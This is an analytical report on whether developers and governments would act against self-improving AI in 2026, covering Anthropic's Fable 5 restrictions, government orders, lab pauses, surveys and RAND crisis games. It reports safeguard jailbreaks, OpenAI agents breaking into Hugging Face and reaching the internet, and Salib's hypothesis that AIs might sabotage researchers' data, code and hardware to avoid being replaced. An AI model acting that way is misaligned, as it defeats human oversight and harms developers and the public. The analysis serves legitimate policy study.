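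### What the limits were for

Anthropic's stated reason was safety. Its *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, expresses concern about speeding up AI development in general, though the company was unsure how severe this risk is. Anthropic was particularly worried about helping other developers build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a written ban does little to stop people who are willing to break it.

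According to the same document, Mythos 5 was not close to replacing Anthropic's research staff, and the company had seen no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. METR estimated that autumn that the pace had about doubled, with AI responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic had therefore acted before it thought the danger was serious, which counts against the idea that a developer will do nothing until a rival is about to catch up. But acting early was easy because the measure affected few customers.

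Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out a gap in the safety argument. Anthropic had limited everyone except itself, although it was the company most able to push the frontier forward. He proposed instead that the company with the best model promise not to use it for frontier research, but let everyone else use it that way (Fortune, 2026). He argued that the frontier then couldn't advance, by definition.

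A follower with access to the leader's best model might overtake the leader. The promise would then bind the follower, and the old leader could start again. Progress might be slower, but several companies would end up close together at the front. This would suit people who mainly fear one dominant company, but not Herd, who fears a growing number of holders of self-improving AI. Under Anthropic's rule, by contrast, the leader keeps advancing and its followers get less help.

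Others suspected a business motive. Just over a week before the release, Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public at a valuation of $965 billion, and investors would be paying in large part for its lead over competitors. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it made it look much more plausible that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) adds that critics found it hypocritical of Anthropic to police copying after training Claude on other people's copyrighted text.

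The restriction fits both motives, because a company that thinks its rivals are careless and a company that wants to beat them would each deny them its best tool and keep using it. Anthropic gave up little by imposing the restriction, which doesn't help to separate the motives either. A sacrifice that only one motive explains, such as giving up its own use of the model for frontier research, would be better evidence, but Anthropic made no such sacrifice. It did forgo two months of general sales of a Mythos-class model that spring, but because of the hacking risk.

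A third group of critics cared more about the result than the motive. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to help lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, said that concentrating these abilities slows science and is "net negative for humanity". He had been predicting such a move for eight months. Howard also complained that the imbalance of power would grow. These critics can agree with Herd about what the limits do, but they see danger in what he regards as containment.

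Nobody has measured how much the limits slow anyone down. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said that Chinese developers might now find it "nearly impossible" to use Anthropic's latest model to speed up their own work. They had been buying access to Claude through resellers, at as little as a tenth of the list price. Resellers can disguise who is making a request, but this doesn't stop a classifier from checking its content. The limits don't apply to models that rivals build themselves, which Chinese developers can use for the same research.

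In its system card, Anthropic also raises the possibility of more drastic interference, in which a widely available model might undermine research at other large AI developers or decisions inside major governments. Anthropic was thinking of a misaligned model acting on its own, and it rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low. But an obedient model could do the same on its owner's orders. If a developer's competitors write most of their code with its model, the developer can sabotage them without breaking into their systems. The hidden limits of June were a very mild version of this, and Anthropic disclosed them in print. They also gave competitors a reason to stop relying on Claude, and if competitors did stop, Anthropic would lose this means of sabotage.

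### The government takes the model offline

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it turned both models off for everyone that day.

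According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the order. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases by the leading companies.

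On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had nonetheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. This account comes from Anthropic, which wanted the controls lifted, and the government hasn't published its own evidence.

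Anthropic also promised the government early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, along with Anthropic staff and computing power to help test it. The company said it would work towards a voluntary industry standard and called for binding rules that apply equally to every frontier developer.

This episode supports Herd's view that a government can take control of a leading developer's AI. After one letter from officials, the company withdrew the most capable public model from hundreds of millions of people within hours, even though it thought the officials were wrong. Law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI.

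The government could also put pressure on Anthropic in other ways. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that open hostility from the White House could have spoiled the company's plan to sell shares. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic had also reportedly resisted a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. It was therefore willing to refuse government requests and accept some harm as a result, but it obeyed a legal order.

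But the government issued this order because it was worried about hackers, not to stop the spread of self-improving AI. The order restricted who could use two models but didn't forbid Anthropic from developing better ones, and it had no effect on foreign developers. The government lifted the restrictions within three weeks in exchange for a better filter and promises of cooperation.

### Promises to pause

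A few days before it released Fable 5, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if its closest competitors verifiably did the same.

Anthropic doesn't think pausing alone would achieve much. Another company, perhaps a less cautious one, would take the lead, and the world would be no closer to deciding together what to do. A useful pause needs several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each has to be able to check on the others. They also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it, and who decides.

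Checking compliance is the hardest part. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, its chips have many other uses, and whoever secretly continues may take the lead. Anthropic cites the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles as proof that verification can work, but adds that such arrangements took decades to build and that AI developers don't have that long. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

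Making a pause conditional on everyone else stopping is how a player behaves in a trust dilemma. It also puts the decision out of Anthropic's hands, because the condition can't be met until somebody builds a way to check that everyone has stopped. Until then, the company can sincerely favour a pause while working as fast as it can. Anthropic has promised to research verification, so its progress is one test of how much the promise means.

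The company used to promise more. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. That change is consistent with its later argument about pausing alone, but it also came as a pause was becoming more expensive. A promise that a company can withdraw before it has to keep it is weak evidence of what the company will do when the stakes are higher.

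In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. More than a thousand people signed within a week.

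Anthropic and its critics disagree partly about what a pause is for. If the danger is a system that escapes its maker's control, a company that stops at least doesn't build that system itself. Stopping alone may only change who owns the first system if the danger is the one Herd fears, that many people will own obedient ones. But every company near the frontier can make Anthropic's argument, and if they all accept it, none will stop first.

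### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused twice without waiting for others to do the same. On 18 August 2026, it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The month before, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Axios reported the halt in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026).

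In a second, more extensive pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to keep testing the barriers around it. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

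These pauses show that a leading company can stop its most valuable work at short notice when something goes wrong. They also cast some doubt on the idea that competition makes any pause impossible. But 11 days is less than a tenth of the four months by which open-weight models trailed the frontier early in 2026, so OpenAI risked little of its lead over the developers of those models. It risked more of its lead over its American competitors, which were much closer.

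OpenAI paused only its own work, and only until it had fixed the problem that prompted each pause. It could tell when to restart because a containment failure has a fairly clear remedy. One company has no such remedy for the spread of self-improving AI, since other developers could still build their own systems however long OpenAI paused. The pauses are good evidence of how a company handles an accident in its own laboratory, but very weak evidence of whether it would try to stop other developers.

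### Washington and Beijing

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow Chinese AI by restricting sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls target independent development, which Anthropic's filters can't affect. In April 2026 the White House also took up the American companies' complaints about distillation and called the copying campaigns industrial-scale theft.

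American policy has been inconsistent, however. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended export controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models, and the Trump administration scrapped it within months. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The decision suggests that in 2025 the president saw the AI race mostly as a commercial contest, since a government that believed those chips might decide the fate of the world would be unlikely to sell them on those terms.

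By September 2026 the American and Chinese governments were discussing the risks. Trump and Xi Jinping held a three-day summit in Washington, after which both governments published statements. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the American fact sheet, which announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits that was to meet by November. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. It is Trump's preferred term, and the White House said that both sides had agreed to use it.

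China's statement was a page long and light on details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks in November. They also planned a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. But they left open what counts as an incident and what each side would have to tell the other about one.

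Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that they agreed people must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither side explained how this would work. President Biden and Xi had made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in November 2024. While Trump and Xi were reaching their agreement, Washington was strengthening a ban on Chinese companies.

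Neither meeting produced a binding limit on recursive self-improvement. A rule about military decisions doesn't cover an AI that designs its successor in a company's data centre. In the United States, the cooperation that followed the Fable affair deals mainly with testing models before release and fixing their safeguards, so a company could follow all of it and still use its best model to build a better one that it never releases.

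The incident channel could still affect decisions about preventive action. If American agencies saw China stockpiling chips and feared a bid for superintelligence, they could ask about it before attacking, and Chinese officials could warn Washington about an escaped model before anyone mistook it for an attack. This would reduce the risk of accidental war. It might also make deliberate sabotage less dangerous, since the attacker could immediately explain that its aims were limited. A lower chance of escalation strengthens the case for acting rather than waiting.

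Since 2022, each country has mostly tried to gain or keep an advantage, and their joint measures have required neither to give anything up. Talks between governments can build trust even when there is very little at the start, but an agreement to stop RSI would require both countries to give up something they currently want.

### From mild measures to drastic ones

Nobody involved in these events thought that the fate of the world depended on the next few weeks. A developer that restricts 0.03 per cent of its traffic has shown that it will act when this requires almost no sacrifice. We cannot infer from this whether it would commit crimes or risk a war to prevent a catastrophe, when both the danger and the sacrifice would be far greater. If the perceived danger grew a thousandfold and the sacrifice only a hundredfold, a company that now does almost nothing might do a great deal. The events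 of 2026 are not enough to estimate either increase.

These actions give some evidence that people act when a specific event has just made the danger concrete. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models after one of them reached the internet, and the government withdrew Fable 5 after somebody found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic is a partial exception, because it restricted its model in response to a general trend. The pattern fits Herd's hope that leaders will respond once the danger is "viscerally obvious". It also suggests that they may return to normal once they have dealt with the particular incident, as both OpenAI and the government did within three weeks.

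Public criticism also led Anthropic to abandon its hidden limits in about a day, although they were legal and hardly anybody would have noticed them. That supports Critch's warning that a company loses the trust of outsiders when it secretly works against them. A company that couldn't withstand a day of complaints from researchers seems unlikely to carry out a much more hostile plan in the open. But Anthropic kept the substance of the policy and gave up only the secrecy, and it might have held out longer if it had believed more was at stake.

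Outsiders learned about the hidden limits because Anthropic published them, which it might not have done. A developer or intelligence agency preparing to sabotage a rival would have strong reasons to keep that secret. The public record is therefore more complete for mild measures than for drastic ones. It contains no case of a leading AI developer attacking a competitor's project to prevent the spread of self-improving AI, but such an attack could have happened without anybody admitting it.

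If developers and governments continue as they have begun, they will start with easy, legal measures. They will withhold their best models, tighten their filters and restrict exports, and consider force only if these fail. That order is sensible, but it gives rivals a long warning. A laboratory that has lost access to American models and chips has already had to find its own, so by the time the first developer considers force, its main targets may be the laboratories that depend on it least.

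## Surveys, interviews and simulated crises

Herd hopes that the first people with self-improving AI will see the danger once they have it, and many of the people trying to build it say they already do. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

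### What AI researchers fear

Seven of the 25 participants still worked at leading AI companies, and four used to. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Only five of the 25 did not rank the risk so highly, so at least two of the seven company researchers did. The number is probably higher, because the least worried participants were mostly academics. All seven said that people at their companies regularly discuss AI that improves itself, and some added that their leaders encourage it.

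The sample is small and probably leans towards people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, found through papers on self-improvement, conference workshops and personal recommendations, and 25 took part. If only 30 per cent of the other 157 shared the fear, the figure for all 182 would be 37 per cent instead of 80.

Fearing automated research is also different from expecting an intelligence explosion. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth. They mentioned shortages of computing power and data, and AI's weakness at telling good research ideas from bad ones.

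The most common worry, raised in 18 interviews, was that automated research would make every other danger from AI arrive sooner. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than institutions could understand or control it. Six worried about concentrated power, because whoever automates research first might gain a permanent lead. Herd has a somewhat different fear, about what happens if there is no single winner.

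Roussel and colleagues cite a far larger survey, from 2023, as one of the sources for the 15 per cent risk in their model. Of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster such as permanent loss of human control, depending on which version of the question they were asked. Respondents gave higher odds when the question named people's inability to control AI as the cause than when it allowed any cause, although the second version includes the first. Roughly half the respondents gave at least even odds to an argument that technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research. AI has improved so much since 2023 that the answers may be different now.

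### Whether companies would keep such AI to themselves

Field and colleagues asked what companies would do with AI that could significantly speed up AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep it for internal use and four expected a public release. The other six expected something in between or thought it would vary by company. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for a looser prediction that companies or governments would increasingly reserve such systems for themselves.

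Withholding a model is the mildest kind of preventive action, but most of the reasons the researchers gave for it had little to do with prevention. In 12 interviews, they said that a company would not want to help its competitors. In ten, they said that a company would earn more by using its chips for its own research than for serving customers. They mentioned security or the danger of others copying the system in only six. A company that withholds its best model for commercial reasons still slows the spread, but it may start selling the model if it needs the money. The most common reason for expecting a public release, given in ten interviews, was investors' demand for revenue.

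Three people doubted that withholding would work for long, since employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and other laboratories make the same discoveries.

None of the 14 main questions was about whether a company would sabotage its rivals or ask its government to stop them, so the interviews cover only the milder actions a first developer might take. The question closest to drastic measures was about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if anyone crosses them. Participants were divided on these. A precise limit, such as a test score, is easier to enforce but may miss the danger it is meant to detect. One company researcher thought checking compliance would be "a nightmare", and others thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Five said they preferred transparency to fixed limits.

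Views in China may differ. A professor there told the interviewers that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money" and that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, don't believe in an intelligence explosion. This is weak evidence about a whole country, but if Chinese leaders don't believe in one either, a condition for MAIM, the standoff based on threats of sabotage, is missing. An American first developer might then have more time, but would also find it harder to get China to agree to a halt.

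Researchers have since become more willing to express concern in public. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request. Such tools would make a slowdown possible, but asking for them is far from promising to slow down.

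### What the public wants

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. The institute's polling found that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the institute, report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports this finding.

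The condition in this question makes it easy to say yes, whether someone expects developers to solve the safety problem next year or never. The question also leaves out the drawbacks of a halt. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objects that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Support might well be lower in a poll that included this objection, and it might be higher in one that asked about a halt with inspections in both countries.

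Support for a halt also doesn't depend on fear of extinction. In 2023, about 60 per cent of people supported the same institute's call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, while a YouGov poll found that 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. If the two samples were alike, at least 17 per cent supported the pause without that concern. They may have been worried about jobs, false information or the power of technology companies, so a treaty that dealt only with superintelligence might disappoint them.

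These polls measure support for a goal. Someone who wants superintelligence delayed may still be horrified by what a government might have to do to enforce a halt, such as inspect foreign data centres or even attack them. The polls also all predate the Hugging Face break-in and the withdrawal of Fable 5 in 2026.

### RAND's crisis exercises

Crisis exercises come closer to the real decision, because players must recommend something before time runs out. Girven, an analyst at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine AGI scenarios over roughly a year, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

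In the standard version, 10 to 16 people play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss courses of action that their imaginary staff has prepared. The crisis then develops, usually for the worse, and they advise the president again. The exercise takes two hours. The table lists three sets of exercises in this series and a European one that uses the same method.

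| Exercise | Runs | Players | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 10–16 a run | China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year; an American company then says it already has AGI |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 in all | A cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles; the culprits turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 in all | A virus designed by AI escapes and causes a pandemic |
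| Germany, the Netherlands and France | 3 | 15–20 a run | Criminals misuse a state-backed model; an equally capable open-weight model then appears |

RAND designed the exercises to find out what officials would need to know and have ready in a crisis, so the findings are mostly about what the players' choices depended on rather than how often they chose sabotage, force, agreement or delay.

Two Moonshots is the closest to Herd's question. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Players who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Those who thought the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, so fast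 that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures.

An AI that convinced its owners of the danger might therefore lead them either to attack or to negotiate, depending on which danger it stressed. Herd's argument includes both the threat that the spread poses to everyone and the advantage of striking first.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the players' response in Robot Insurgency depended on whom they blamed for the attack. They would treat a Chinese attack as an act of war and prepare to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate with China at once to lock down computer networks. They could not pursue both responses together. Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming also pushed them towards more aggressive, preventive measures.

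The attacker in Herd's scenario is a person whose AI obeys an order to hide. Such an attacker might be even harder to identify than a rogue AI, because investigators could find the AI without finding its owner. A government that blamed the wrong country might start a war with it, and the attacker would have good reason to encourage the mistake.

The European exercises, which RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila, included a form of proliferation. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. Senior officials played cabinet ministers whose government had funded the model that criminals were using. To act against the developer, ministers had to admit their own failure and damage a national asset. They could still put pressure on the developer until an open-weight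 model with the same abilities and few safeguards appeared.

The officials spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem. They relied on the developer's account of its model's risks and found international negotiations too slow to help. They focused on protecting important systems, restricting access to the model and working with allies, rather than on using force to stop the spread. This fits Herd's original forecast that people in charge may not act, but cybercrime is a much smaller threat than an attack that could end a country.

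### Intelligence Rising

RAND's players are all on the same side, so nobody has to negotiate with an opponent with their own plans. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game, different players act for the American and Chinese governments and for AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They choose what to research and how to deal with one another as AI becomes more powerful.

The people who ran 43 of these games over four years found that races to build better AI made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Computer security mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

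These are the impressions of facilitators, who may remember dramatic betrayals better than agreements that held. The game's designers also decided how fast AI would improve and what it could do. If their rules make AI decisive in war, players have good reason to race, and their racing is little evidence that AI would be decisive in reality.

### How well players stand in for leaders

Few of the players in these games make such decisions in real life. Current or former senior American officials filled only seven of the 50 places in Robot Insurgency, government staff filled ten, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. One group consisted entirely of people with government experience, while another had just one such person among 12. Senior policymakers did take part in all three European exercises, but they played ministers rather than themselves.

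RAND also chose which dangers to present. Smith and colleagues say the team deliberately emphasised loss of control in Robot Insurgency because people often describe that risk as very large. Players can question the evidence but have to accept the crisis. None of the four scenarios in the table gives players an obedient AI that could disarm every rival, so they don't face the choice that matters most to Herd.

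Players in a simulated crisis don't risk causing deaths or going to prison for a bad decision, so they may recommend a strike they would never order in reality. They may also be more cautious than a real leader who is afraid of losing office. The format probably encourages action, because a facilitator is there to draw out responses and a group that decided to wait would have little left to discuss. A two-hour game also leaves no time for the kind of study that weakened the case for attacking China's nuclear plants in the 1960s, though a first developer with a short lead might not have time for it either.

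### Where words and conduct differ

In the nuclear cases, leaders often did less than their stated alarm implied. Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be intolerable, but the United States accepted it. Similarly, AI researchers have so far called the automation of their work a grave danger while continuing to automate it. Both examples suggest that people will do less about a danger than their survey answers imply.

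The players in Two Moonshots behaved more like real governments. Those who saw China mainly as a rival wanted to counter its programme, just as states have been more likely to consider attacking the nuclear plants of countries they had already fought.

Predictions about companies had mixed success in 2026. Anthropic sold Claude Fable 5 to the public but limited the model's help with building frontier AI, which is close to what the six researchers with in-between views expected. In seven of the 25 interviews, interviewees said that governments might step in to stop companies from keeping such AI to themselves. "The US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them," one company researcher said. The government did intervene in June 2026, but to make a model less available rather than more.

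The RAND players who favoured an understanding with China only had to advise the president, so their exercise didn't test whether China would accept one. American officials had to negotiate with the Soviet Union in 1946, and the Baruch Plan failed over which side would give up its advantage first. In Intelligence Rising, people play the other side too, and their fragile agreements resemble the history of nuclear negotiations more closely than RAND's recommendations do.

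## Whether AI advice could make leaders see the danger

In RAND's exercises, a human expert told the players what was at stake, but the first developer of self-improving AI could ask the AI instead. Herd hopes that an AI that reasons about strategy better than any human adviser will explain to its owners what happens if others get the same technology, and that they will believe it and act in time.

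Any of these steps can fail. The owners may never ask, because they built the system to do research and don't see world politics as their job. The AI may flatter them. They may distrust a sound answer, or understand it and still do nothing. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, to use an invented figure, the whole chain would succeed about 24 per cent of the time. Asking again improves the odds, but an owner who refuses on moral or political grounds to order a sabotage campaign may keep refusing however many times they consult the AI.

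The argument also assumes that a better strategist would share Herd's alarm, but such a strategist might conclude that deterrence will hold. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd acknowledges that AIs may find "coordination strategies no human has yet thought of", which could let several owners coexist indefinitely.

### An AI with reasons not to build its successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that it threatens people, because it may have different goals and more power to pursue them. This counters the usual argument that an AI that could improve itself would do so, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more ability. Salib adds that words such as "want" and "fear" can be metaphors here, since his argument requires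 only a system that acts as if it had goals.

His example is an AI that people train to make paper clips. Training rewarded it for bending metal into the right shape, so it came to value bending metal. It then trains a successor on the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting. The human designers would call this an improvement, but it is a disaster for the original AI, which now has to compete for metal with a stronger AI. Copying the reward doesn't copy the goals, because goals form during training and are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret.

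Whether an AI would refrain from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning a better system with its own goals. Salib works through the six possible orders.

| Order in which the abilities emerge | What the AI does | Apparent danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise risk, align | Improves itself for a while, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
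| Improve, align, recognise risk | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| Recognise risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognise risk, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects AI systems to gain the easier abilities first. To recognise the risk, a system only has to know that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. To improve itself, it must also be able to do frontier machine learning research. Alignment looks hardest, because there are many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that also shares its maker's goals. The same ranking holds for people: most can follow the plot of a *Terminator* film, few can improve on a leading AI model,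 and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore thinks the order in the table's third row is by far the most likely, and he predicts that AI progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

He thinks that if he is wrong about the order, the reason would often be good news. AI would probably learn alignment before self-improvement only if alignment were the easier problem, and then people would probably solve it soon too.

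Salib also suggests that a handful of such AIs might cooperate to stop people from building anything better. This would be something like a pivotal act that no human had ordered. The AIs could corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code or damage their hardware. They would have an extra motive, since developers tend to stop running old models once they have new ones.

Readers of a shorter version that Salib posted online objected that an AI can improve in many ways without putting a successor in charge. It could learn more about the world, run more copies of itself, design faster processors, or train narrow systems to use as tools. It could delete each copy after a single task, before the copy's goals could drift, or make small changes and keep backups. Salib answered that the safer changes are probably also less powerful, and that an AI whose goals had shifted would not want to restore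 the old version.

Other objections are harder to answer. An AI that learns to align a successor with itself is no safer for people, so in Salib's safest cases, waiting only delays the danger. An AI that expects its owners to delete it may prefer an imperfect successor to none, and one reader said he would make the same choice. Another doubted that reckless self-improvement requires much self-awareness if the system has enough computing power to waste on failed attempts.

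Little evidence since 2024 supports the predicted plateau. Models can explain the risk and now do much of the work at leading laboratories, and progress has sped up. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked a commercial AI to train a small language model from scratch and then improve it, and it did both without further help. The resulting model was far too weak to threaten the system that made it, so the test is weak evidence of what that system would do with a real rival. Salib's prediction also concerns AIs that pursue their own goals and have some say in AI development, whereas today's models mostly do what researchers ask.

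Herd assumes that the first self-improving AI will also be obedient, and an obedient AI would build its successor if its owner ordered it to, whatever happened to it afterwards. Salib's reasoning would then matter mainly as advice the AI could give its owner. An owner who wants a better system needs to know whether it will obey him as reliably as the present one does, and an honest AI might have to answer that it can't promise this. Because the warning concerns the owner's own power, it may get his attention sooner than one about world politics. But it gives him a reason to slow his own project, and no reason to stop anyone else's unless he fears that a rival's successor will escape its owner.

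Anthropic writes that if AI takes over AI research entirely, models might solve alignment in ways that people have missed, or be "sufficiently wise to halt development" if they can't. It offers no evidence for this and says alignment is among the things it is least certain about in such a future. It also describes the opposite outcome, in which rare flaws in today's models grow as the models build their successors, until people lose control. A model that halted the work against instructions would no longer be intent-aligned in Herd's sense. Its owner could replace it with a more compliant one, and rivals' models would continue the work in any case.

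### How far AI can change minds

Researchers have tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people, nearly all of them ordinary citizens. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it using evidence that addressed each person's reasons for believing it. A control group talked to the AI about something else. After the researchers' September 2026 correction, the main analyses include 2,044 people. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and the effect remained two months later.

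The AI's arguments were also accurate. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the claims checked as true and none as false. Nieman Lab reported that the conversations worked even on people who strongly distrust AI, which gives some support to Herd's hope that owners would believe what they hear. But a leader who asks what proliferation would lead to is asking about the future, so the AI can offer arguments but not the kind of documents it could show someone who thinks the moon landings were fake.

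*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that where extra training and better instructions made AI models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. The researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent. Both had more effect than tailoring the message to the listener or using a larger model, and they worked by getting the AI to include more information. An AI adviser that its developer had tuned to win over a sceptical president might therefore be less accurate.

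*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI with skilled human persuaders in a series of experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the experiments on policy, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, argued about it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved their ratings than a neutral chat did. The AI figures are the human scores plus AI's measured advantage.

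| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching, in a second experiment | 9.7 |
| AI, first experiment | about 13 |
| AI, second experiment | about 14 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them, but it helped them little. The AI normally wrote nearly 300 words in each reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. But when the researchers held the AI to a human pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

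A head of government already gets long briefings from a large staff, so an AI that supplies more facts faster would probably sway him less than it would a member of the public. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). A superhuman strategist might also have better arguments, but nobody can test that yet.

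It is also unclear how long such effects last outside a study. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, reports in its title a much weaker result than the conspiracy study would suggest. But Costello and colleagues' participants sat down to discuss one belief in detail, which is very different from meeting covert persuasion in daily life. A first developer questioning its own AI would be more like those participants.

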